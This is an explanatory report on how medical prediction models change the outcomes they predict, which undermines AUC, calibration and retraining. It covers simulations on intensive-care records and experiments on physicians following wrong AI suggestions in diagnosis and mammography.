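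Physicians then start prescribing the drug to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent. In the next similar group of 200 people, only 15 of those at high risk have a heart attack, while the low-risk group still has 10. Sensitivity is now 15/25, or 0.60, and specificity is 90/175, or 0.51. The drug has prevented 15 heart attacks, but the AUC has fallen to 0.56, little better than chance.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call this pattern "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital may withdraw a useful model because of it. The sepsis warnings that prompted physicians to prevent low blood pressure had the same problem. There may also be a cost in trust, since people who see that a predicted event did not happen may conclude that the model was wrong, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out.

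Regulators' guidance does little to prevent either mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that FDA and European Medicines Agency documents on monitoring models after release focused on predictive performance. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the radiotherapy model and question the cholesterol one.

### Calibration breaks, and retraining restores it

Calibration is more informative here, because it compares the predicted rate in each group with the observed one. Count treatment as 1 and no treatment as 0. The change in a group's event rate after release is then

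(new treatment − old treatment) × (rate with treatment − rate without it).

For patients with fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20), or −0.20. The model predicts that 40 per cent will survive, and 20 per cent do.

Theorem 10 follows from this formula. A model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after release only if the product is zero for every group, which means that either the group's treatment did not change or treatment makes no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

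That conclusion is too strong for treatments with side effects, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the centre had used a model that predicts death and had treated only the higher-risk patients, those with fast tumours. Patients with slow tumours would have lost a treatment that had no effect on their survival. Survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 per cent and the model would have remained calibrated, yet 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

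A loss of calibration therefore shows that something has changed, but not what. The cholesterol model also loses calibration, since it predicts a 30 per cent risk of heart attack for a group in which 15 per cent have one. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. If someone notices that the radiotherapy model overestimates survival, the standard response is to retrain it.

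Suppose the developer retrains the model on records made since its release. It now predicts 60 per cent survival for slow tumours and 20 per cent for fast ones, and both figures are correct. Because 20 per cent is below the threshold, the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours. The next year's records show the same survival rates, so retraining again produces the same model. The model is perfectly calibrated on current patients and has an AUC of 0.71, but 20 more patients in every 200 die than when the centre treated everyone. This doesn't contradict Theorem 10, because the retrained model no longer fits the records from before the first release.

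Retraining has also made the policy harder to reverse. If the centre had set the threshold at 30 per cent from the start, it would have kept treating patients with fast tumours, because the first model predicted 40 per cent for them. Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent now would still exclude these patients, because the retrained model predicts 20 per cent.

### Stable models and good models

A model that retraining leaves unchanged is performatively stable, in the terminology of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict. Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the data that result when people act on the model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of prediction error. Each round of retraining picks the parameters that would have had the smallest average loss on data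 shaped by the previous model:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) over records *Z* from *D*(*θ*ₜ).

A model is stable if this step returns the same *θ*. A performatively optimal model has the smallest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. To find one, a developer would have to account for how changing the model changes the data.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The model sees a feature *x*, which is 1 or −1, and predicts the chance of heads as ½ + *θx*. The true chance is ½ + *μx* + *εθx*, so the prediction makes the predicted side more likely, with strength *ε*. With *μ* = 0.10 and *ε* = 0.25, a starting value of *θ* = 0.10 would be correct if predictions had no effect. But when *x* is 1, the model predicts a 60 per cent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 62.5 per cent of the time. Retraining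 raises *θ* to 0.125, then to 0.131, and it settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*), or 0.133. The predicted chance and the actual frequency of heads are then both 63.3 per cent.

The optimal model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or 0.20. It is miscalibrated, because it predicts a 70 per cent chance of heads when the true chance is 65 per cent. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller than a calibrated model's, because its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

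In the radiotherapy example, the same incentive favours the harmful model. If a model correctly predicts a survival rate *p*, its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.24 for a group with 60 or 40 per cent survival, but 0.16 for a group with 20 per cent survival. The average error over both groups therefore falls from 0.24 when everyone is treated to 0.20 when patients with fast tumours are not. With a threshold of 50 per cent, no other model does better, so the retrained model is both stable and optimal even though more patients die. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that a loss function can also reward good outcomes instead of accurate predictions. Judged by survival, the best policy would give radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours.

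Retraining doesn't always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is smooth and has a sufficiently pronounced minimum, and if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Perdomo points out that decisions based on a threshold violate the last condition. If the prediction for fast tumours moves from 50 to 51 per cent, the centre resumes treatment and survival doubles.

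With the cholesterol model, the recorded risk in the high-risk group falls to 15 per cent after physicians start prescribing the drug. A model retrained only on those records predicts 15 per cent, which is below the threshold, so physicians stop prescribing. The risk returns to 30 per cent, the next version predicts 30 per cent, and physicians start prescribing again. Retraining therefore repeatedly cancels the helpful cholesterol policy, while it keeps the harmful radiotherapy policy in place. A developer who knew which patients had taken the drug could avoid this, but the retraining procedure as defined ignores treatment.

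Perdomo proved that some predictions always agree with the outcomes they produce, even with thresholds, if the model may choose its predictions partly at random. In the cholesterol example, such a model would give two thirds of the high-risk patients a prediction just above 20 per cent and the rest a prediction of exactly 20 per cent. The first group takes the drug and has a risk of 15 per cent, while the second does not and has a risk of 30 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent, as predicted, but a third of the patients go without a drug that would have helped them.

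Perdomo shows that predictions of this kind are also stable when outcomes are yes-or-no. They can still be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is at most 50 per cent, and one point below it otherwise. A model that switches at random between 50 per cent and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is about 0.25, the largest of any model. A model that always predicted 0 would have an error of only 0.01. Someone who saw only the data from the first model might think it had no influence on events and was "just a great predictor".

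Research on the subject still focuses on how well models predict the data they produce, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines the field's aim in those terms. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for reaching stability with few releases, since releasing a new model often costs far more than collecting data. This method would not help the radiotherapy centre, because the centre's model becomes stable after one retraining.

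*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) raises a more basic objection. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues compares models in use with one another, but not with the case in which no model is in use, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. Yet the evidence that the radiotherapy model is harmful is exactly this kind of comparison, between survival with the model in use and the 50 per cent survival before its release.

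### How far the proof reaches

Real models usually combine many features, and physicians have usually treated some patients and not others before a model is introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to later work. They also leave out policies that don't use a threshold, and harm to groups that the model's features don't identify. Using their table also requires assuming that the new policy caused every change in the AUC. If the centre had introduced a better drug for slow tumours at the same time, the AUC would have risen for that reason too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model that a hospital released without a proper evaluation did harm.

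The proof also assumes that physicians always follow the threshold, though the AUC can mislead even if they don't. Suppose they still gave radiotherapy to half of the patients with fast tumours, chosen without regard to how ill they were. Survival in that group would be 30 per cent instead of 20, and the AUC would still rise, to 0.65. But the records would then include treated and untreated patients with the same kind of tumour, and comparing them would show that radiotherapy helped, which could expose the harm.

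The centre could also compare survival before and after the release, which in the example would show a fall from 50 to 40 per cent. In practice, other changes in care or a general trend might explain such a fall, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers. They do not settle how a developer should then plan safe updates.

*Just Trial Once* (2025) addresses part of that question by using the results of one randomised trial to estimate, or at least bound, the outcomes that a later, untested version would produce. It assumes that for the same treatment decision, patients do no worse when the model performs better. For example, a physician should respond at least as well to an alert from a reliable model as to one from a model with many false alarms. The assumption is plausible, but the developer still has to measure performance, and an AUC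 from records that the model has influenced could be misleading.

Trial data can also help correct the AUC itself. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) develops a method and applies it to data from a hospital that randomly assigned discharged patients to receive check-in phone calls or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicted readmissions better than the index it already used. If the calls prevent readmissions, correct warnings can look false, as in the cholesterol example. Without a trial, it may be unclear whether predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a way to test this.

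van Amsterdam and colleagues would rather have developers build a different kind of model, one that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. For fast tumours, it would give 40 per cent survival with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without, and for slow tumours 60 per cent either way. The centre could then see whom to treat. To fit such a model, developers need either large randomised trials or records in which they know every important reason why physicians treated some patients and not others. Once the centre has stopped treating fast tumours, its new records contain no evidence for the 40 per cent.

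Such models can also score worse on the usual measures. Patients who take blood-pressure drugs often have a higher risk to begin with, so in ordinary records the drugs may appear to raise the risk. A developer can replace that misleading estimate with the drugs' true effect, but according to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), this reduces both discrimination and calibration. The paper proposes using one model for the patient's risk under current treatment and a second for the effect of changing it. Without such an arrangement, a hospital that compares models by AUC may reject the one that would help it choose the right treatment.

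## Simulations of retraining on records the model has shaped

The radiotherapy example had two kinds of patient and a model with exact survival figures for each group. Other researchers have tested retraining with standard machine-learning models and the records of thousands of intensive-care patients. They have a model make predictions for these patients, then change some of the real outcomes to what might have happened if physicians had acted on the predictions. Finally, they retrain the model on the altered records. Unlike a hospital, they still have the original outcomes for comparison.

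The outcomes changed in each simulation depend on the effect under study. When a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and physicians end treatment as a result, the patient's death enters the records and makes the prediction look correct. A correct prediction of death can instead prompt treatment that saves the patient, so the records show a survivor and the prediction looks wrong.

### Wrong predictions that come true

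Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the first effect in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. About 10 per cent of the patients had died. The model predicted death from 47 features, mainly vital signs and blood tests. When it wrongly predicted death, the simulated physicians followed the prediction with a fixed probability, which Adam and colleagues call trust. If they followed it, they gave palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient died. When the model wrongly predicted survival, the patient received treatment and died anyway, so the error was visible in the records.

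In one experiment, the model started with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, meaning it flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. After each batch of new records, Adam and colleagues updated the model and reset its threshold to keep the recorded false positive rate at 20 per cent. They measured the true rate on separate patients whose outcomes they had not altered. When physicians always followed the model, the true rate kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, stayed stable.

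A simplified calculation shows how resetting the threshold can cause this. Suppose 900 patients would survive with treatment and the model flags 180 of them. If physicians follow every prediction, all 180 die. The records then contain 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged, so the recorded false positive rate is zero. To bring it back to 20 per cent, the developer lowers the threshold until the model also flags 144 of the 720. In the next group of 900 similar patients, the model flags 324 (180 + 144), or 36 per cent. If *f* is the true false positive rate and *γ* is the level of trust, the true rate after the next update is 0.2 + 0.8*γf*.

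| Trust | At release | After one update | After two updates | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 34% | 45% | 71% |
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 33% |

With complete trust, the model eventually flags everyone, while with 50 per cent trust the rate settles at a third. The calculation assumes that the ranking never changes and that the developer sets the threshold using only the newest records. Adam and colleagues also used the original training data, which should slow the rise. But they too found that the false positive rate rose more slowly with trust between 50 and 90 per cent than with complete trust.

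In another simulation, physicians' trust fell as the model's errors increased. This slowed the rise for one type of model but not for another. Even the favourable result is optimistic, because the simulated physicians adjusted their trust using the model's error rate on clean records. Real physicians would see only the altered records, in which the wrong predictions appear correct.

Adam and colleagues then trained a model on records from 1996 and 1997 and tested it on each later year. A model updated every year did much better than one that was never updated when predictions did not affect outcomes, but worse when wrong predictions came true. Refitting the model only on the past year's records was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt after the hospital changed its record system. Including all the older records helped because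 most of them still had correct labels.

### When some physicians disagree

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, repeated the test with neural networks. In most of their experiments every false positive came true, as it might if the software made the decisions alone. They also compared two models that initially added about the same number of false deaths to the records. One had a false positive rate of 20 per cent, and half of its false positives came true. It deteriorated considerably less than the other, which had a rate of 10 per cent but whose false positives all came true.

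The difference came from which patients had wrong labels. Only some of the first model's errors came true, at random, so the records contained similar patients with both outcomes. The second model's stricter threshold avoided errors only among borderline patients. Everyone it still wrongly flagged died, so the records contained no survivors among those patients as evidence that the flags were wrong.

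This supports the earlier point that even a few dissenting physicians can supply missing evidence. But real physicians don't disagree at random. They probably overrule a model most often when its mistake is obvious. If so, its less obvious wrong predictions would still come true nearly every time.

Disagreement also helps only if retraining accounts for which treatment patients received. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. Suppose better ECMO machines could now save 30 of every 100 transplant patients with severe lung failure, and that none survive without one. If physicians always follow the model, recorded survival is zero. If they override it and give ECMO to 20 of every 100 patients, six survive. A model retrained without treatment data then predicts 6 per cent survival, so the hospital continues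 to refuse ECMO. Physicians would have to override the model for more than a third of these patients before the prediction passed 10 per cent. But a developer who looked only at the patients who received ECMO would find that 6 of 20, or 30 per cent, had survived.

Developers can also reduce the damage by choosing the threshold and model carefully. Adam and colleagues found that a common way of setting the threshold gave a false positive rate of 19 per cent on the hospital data. A threshold with a rate of 9 per cent gave slightly worse results at first but a better model in later years. Larger networks deteriorated more when the false positive rate was high, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. A hospital can't use either measure to find out whether its own model is deteriorating. It can't use a silent trial either, because physicians don't see the model's predictions in such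 a trial and so the predictions have no effect on care.

To detect the problem, Adam and colleagues suggest comparing the model's recorded sensitivity before and after release, and treating a sudden rise as a warning. Suppose the model flags 70 of 100 patients who would die even with treatment, a sensitivity of 70 per cent, and wrongly flags 180 others. If physicians follow every prediction, those 180 will die too, and the records will show 280 deaths, 250 of them flagged, for a sensitivity of 89 per cent. In their trials, the warning sometimes came late. For one model trained on 100 patients, the test detected a change after only 30 new patients, but the false positive rate had already risen from 20 to 46 per cent. The test also does not distinguish a harmful rise from a real improvement, so a hospital would probably take a rise from 70 to 89 per cent as good news.

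### Correct predictions that look wrong

The second effect arises when a model works as intended. Balcarcel and colleagues call such a model a "victim of its own success", a phrase also used in the title of a 2019 paper by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh. The sepsis warnings and the cholesterol model were both examples.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023. The simulation's key assumption is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that physicians act on with a good outcome. Vaid and colleagues tried rates from zero to 75 per cent.

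For the retraining test, the researchers divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, changed some deaths to survivals to represent deaths that physicians prevented, and retrained it. After each round they set the threshold so that the model flagged 90 per cent of the patients who died. In the Boston data, with an effective intervention rate of only 5 per cent, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. In the published version of the study, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the retrained model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when the records omit the prevented deaths.

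The loss of specificity depended surprisingly little on how often physicians responded successfully. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the rate of successful responses was 5 per cent, and to 0.41 when it was 50 per cent. A tenfold increase in the rate raised the loss only from 0.12 to 0.19.

Another assumption may explain part of the loss at the lower rate. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that physicians neglected some patients because of a low score, so they changed the outcome to death for 1 per cent of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated as safe. They used the same share at every effective intervention rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model must catch 90 per cent of the deaths, so it can miss 10. If it correctly rates 450 survivors as safe, neglect adds four or five deaths among patients with low scores. These would make up almost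 half of the deaths the model can miss, so it must catch more of the others, which requires a lower threshold and causes more false alarms. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Vaid and colleagues report that retraining did damage even with little or no neglect.

A study of a working system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch predicts which patients on the medical wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Alerts that clinicians already expected probably change little, and those they reject may change nothing. Colacci and colleagues judged an effective intervention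 rate of 10 per cent to be closest to what they observed. In their simulations at that rate, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 per cent, although the changes added up over time.

That is a much smaller change than the fall of 0.08 in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, which assumed only half as many successful responses. The two simulations differed in their patients, predicted outcomes and handling of neglect, so comparing them doesn't show which estimate is more accurate for other hospitals. But Colacci and colleagues based their assumption on observed alerts instead of choosing a range of possible values.

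### Whether the next round corrects the error

*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* explains why replacing a successful model can be dangerous. The old model's warnings helped cause the outcomes in the records. A new model fitted to these records predicts what happens to patients when physicians receive the old warnings, so its predictions become wrong once the old model is gone.

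As with the cholesterol model, the next round can correct such an error. If a new sepsis model underestimates the risk and physicians stop giving fluids, more patients develop low blood pressure. Retraining on their records can then raise the model's estimate.

When a wrong prediction of death comes true, no such contradiction appears, and retraining produces a stable but harmful model like the radiotherapy centre's. The second effect therefore damages a model without necessarily hiding its errors, and only the first closely fits the argument of Froomkin and colleagues.

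Even so, a hospital that looks only at accuracy could have trouble telling the two apart. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest also measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model. If they nearly always act on its warnings and the warnings seem to get less accurate, the apparent decline may mean that treatment is working. But the measure shows only that this explanation is possible, because a useless model that everyone follows could also become less accurate.

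### Several models in one hospital

Even if a hospital never retrains a model, that model can affect others trained later. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues first introduced a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and then trained a new model to predict death. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which had occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When physicians in the simulation prevented some of the kidney injuries, they also prevented some of these deaths. This removed 18 deaths from the training data at an effective intervention rate of 5 per cent, and 185 at 50 per cent.

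The new model's AUC fell from 0.86 but stayed at or above 0.83, while its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the lower rate and to 0.54 at the higher one. Vaid and colleagues expect the effect to add up when a hospital uses several models, because death can also follow from conditions such as sepsis and pneumonia. A developer who trained only the last model might not know that the others had changed the records.

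A third simulation ran the two models at the same time. Whenever physicians acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction no longer applied. Here the result depended heavily on compliance. If physicians acted on 10 per cent of the correct warnings, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 predictions of death became invalid. At 75 per cent, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. The share of all predictions that were both valid and correct then fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. These errors need not last, because the hospital can run both models again after each change in treatment, although collecting new measurements costs money.

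### Patients whom nobody tests

All the intensive care simulations assume that the hospital records whether each patient died or had the predicted complication. In the embolism case, the physician never ordered the scan, so the records list a sick patient as healthy. Adam and colleagues point out that their results apply equally if false negatives, rather than false positives, become the labels.

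*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* (2024) uses four simulations to study this problem in medicine generally, where it can arise without AI. Physicians diagnose severe cases more readily than mild ones, and researchers learn what the disease looks like from the diagnosed cases. As a result, both groups underestimate how common and how varied the disease is. Physicians who rely on this research become even less likely to recognise a mild case.

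An invented example shows how far this could go. Each year 50 people develop a severe form of a disease and 50 a mild form. Physicians diagnose 45 of the severe cases every year. In the first year they also diagnose half of the mild ones, so 25 of the 70 known cases, or 36 per cent, are mild. Suppose that from then on their chance of recognising a mild case equals the share of mild cases among the previous year's diagnoses. They find 36 per cent of the mild cases in the second year, 28 per cent in the third and 24 per cent in the fourth. The share eventually settles at 10 per cent. Physicians then know of only 50 cases a year, 45 of them severe, although 100 people still fall ill.

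The same can happen to a group of patients whom physicians test less often. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease, and testing finds 80 of them in the first group but only 40 in the second. A model that treats untested people as healthy will learn risks of 8 and 4 per cent. If the hospital then tests only people with a predicted risk above 5 per cent, it will find no cases in the second group. Retraining on the new records lowers that group's predicted risk to zero. More records would not correct this error, because every new record from that group would also lack a test.

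*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* includes a simulation of a progressive disease. Such a disease can eventually become severe enough for physicians to recognise, so the error may be temporary for an individual patient. But the error can still delay diagnosis and treatment, sometimes for longer in one group than in another.

### Giving less weight to influenced outcomes

A developer might prevent these problems by leaving out the affected records or counting them less. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) propose giving an outcome less statistical weight if an earlier prediction influenced it. Their proposal is for models that help physicians decide whether further treatment is pointless. They concede that this could leave the model with less to learn from. They suggest that in large data sets, developers might also identify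 decisions made without the model, or patients who were treated despite a predicted poor outcome.

How well this works depends on whether the records include enough such patients. Suppose 900 patients did not receive a treatment because of a model's prediction, and 20 per cent of them survived. Another 100 similar patients received it because their physicians never saw the prediction, and 40 per cent survived. Counting everyone equally gives a survival rate of 22 per cent. Counting each influenced patient as a tenth of a patient raises it to 31 per cent, and leaving them out raises it to 40 per cent, though this figure rests on only 100 patients. If the model influenced all 1,000, any weight above zero gives 20 per cent, and a weight of zero leaves no data. The method therefore fails where physicians follow the model most uniformly. Patients treated despite a poor prediction may also skew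 the estimate, since physicians probably made exceptions for those who seemed most likely to recover.

Leaving records out had mixed results in the simulations. Adam and colleagues compared several methods with an ideal one that removed exactly the patients whose labels the model had corrupted. Dropping every patient the model had flagged came closest to the ideal. On this hospital's data, however, dropping these patients improved the AUC even when predictions had no effect on outcomes, so this result may not carry over to other data. The method also removes from the new data every death that the model correctly predicted and leaves only those it missed. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, leaving out patients whose care the predictions had changed did not fully restore performance.

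Colacci and colleagues left out only patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. They found this may reduce the damage. But it could also create a new error. Suppose that of 100 patients with an alert, 40 deteriorate, 10 avoid it because of treatment, and 50 were never in danger. Without treatment, 50 of the 100 would have deteriorated. Once the developer removes the 60 who stayed well, every remaining patient with an alert has deteriorated, so a retrained model could put the risk for such patients at 100 per cent. The error might not lower the AUC, because these patients would still rank above the others.

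All of these methods work better if the hospital knows which predictions changed a patient's care. To know this, it must record who saw each output, when they saw it and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues warn that without such records, developers may have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction, including those whose physicians ignored it. They add that hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had systems to keep these records. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems promptly begin tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Even a complete log would not always show whether a prediction changed care, since a physician may see a low score and then make the decision he would have made anyway.

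### AI-written notes as training data

Generative AI can influence future training data more directly, by drafting the notes that developers use to train later systems. One way to check a diagnostic model, mentioned earlier, is to take the correct diagnosis from a radiologist's report. If software drafted the report and the radiologist signed it without changes, the supposedly independent diagnosis is the software's own output. Vaid and colleagues expect the effects they simulated to extend to models that use notes and images, because the labels come from the same records.

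According to ACP Internist, an editorial published with the study compares the decline of retrained hospital models to the collapse of language models repeatedly trained on their own output. The comparison is imperfect because, in a hospital, new patients keep arriving and clinicians can correct a draft before signing it. How much they correct therefore matters, just as trust did for predictions of death.

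Suppose a system that drafts clinical notes omits the instruction to return if chest pain recurs as often as the notes it learned from did, and also drops it from 2 per cent of the remaining notes. If clinicians restore half of the missing instructions before each retraining, the share of signed notes without the instruction settles at about 2 per cent. If they restore a tenth, the share rises to about 15 per cent. If they restore none, it rises with every retraining until the instruction disappears. These rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would require comparing drafts and signed notes with what was said during the visit.

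Kantor (2026), in *The confidence game*, expects the problem to grow. He argues that hidden errors can accumulate faster than people remove them and then become part of later systems. He also worries that clinicians who train with AI may never develop the judgment to supervise it, which would reduce the correction the example depends on. Kantor measures neither effect. He suggests that safety may require systems with truly different origins, because models trained on the same texts by the same methods can fail in the same way. If two similarly trained models both omit the instruction about chest pain, comparing their notes will not reveal the omission.

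## Experiments on whether physicians follow wrong outputs

The simulations required an assumption about how often physicians follow a wrong prediction, but experimenters can measure this. Ideally, they also measure how accurately physicians diagnose without the AI's output, because a physician who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. Several of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

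### Wrong advice from language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to judge the output of language models. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

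The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9 per cent with the original recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set. If these averages cover all six cases, as the design suggests, the drop in the three flawed cases was about twice as large, or nearly 29 points for the leading diagnosis. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. No group was assigned to work without ChatGPT, so the physicians with flawed recommendations may have done worse than they would have alone, or they may only have missed the help that the others received.

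A trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that physicians can avoid some of these mistakes. All 72 participants could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of its six recommendations. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Because the errors were inserted, there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. If an error came from texts or training methods shared by all the models, as Kantor fears, the traffic light might not warn physicians about it.

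Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a system made by itself. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the system's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. With the system's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

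In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or 35 per cent. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small. Looking for a supporting source was a sensible check, since the system was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters found one and on 66 per cent of the others. But most of the errors that physicians accepted had passed this check.

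### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram looks on a scale called BI-RADS. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30 per cent of an AI's grades by one category without telling the six radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade before judging the image, they followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 cases, or 36 per cent. When they judged the image first, they changed a correct judgment to match the AI's wrong grade in 61 of 180 cases.

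The order therefore made little difference here. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that researchers at Columbia University found a clearer effect, with physicians deferring more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

Pesapane's team also added heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. With these, the radiologists followed only about 18 per cent of the wrong grades. But the heatmap session always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

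For hidden errors, whether the AI misses a disease or raises a false alarm matters as much as how often it errs. For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues chose 60 breast screening cases, including 14 in which a commercial AI product missed the cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme examined the cases without AI and again six weeks later with the product. With AI, the readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Their specificity on the false alarms rose from 21 to 39 per cent, so they did not simply follow the product. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cases with missed cancers, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

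AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' conclusion that readers may dismiss false alarms and that vendors should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers. If the result holds generally, it could make AI errors harder to correct, because these readers resisted false alarms, which hospitals would usually have found anyway, and went along with the AI's misses, which tend to leave no evidence of an error. But the study had only ten readers, and no group read the cases twice without AI.

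Other evidence doesn't show the same asymmetry between false negatives and false positives. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12 per cent of cases, and readers followed 70 per cent of its false negatives and 76 per cent of its false positives. They would probably have made some of these mistakes without the AI, since their unaided AUC was only 0.69.

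### Earlier experiments

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work on computer-aided detection from before current AI, in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice written by human experts, but half of the participants were told that it came from an AI. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent diagnosed both of these cases correctly and 28 per cent got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17 per cent got both right and 42 per cent got both wrong. Radiologists were therefore right in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38 per cent.

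The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as often. Physicians' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS suggestion from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

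| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate how many errors the suggestions caused. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a real product.

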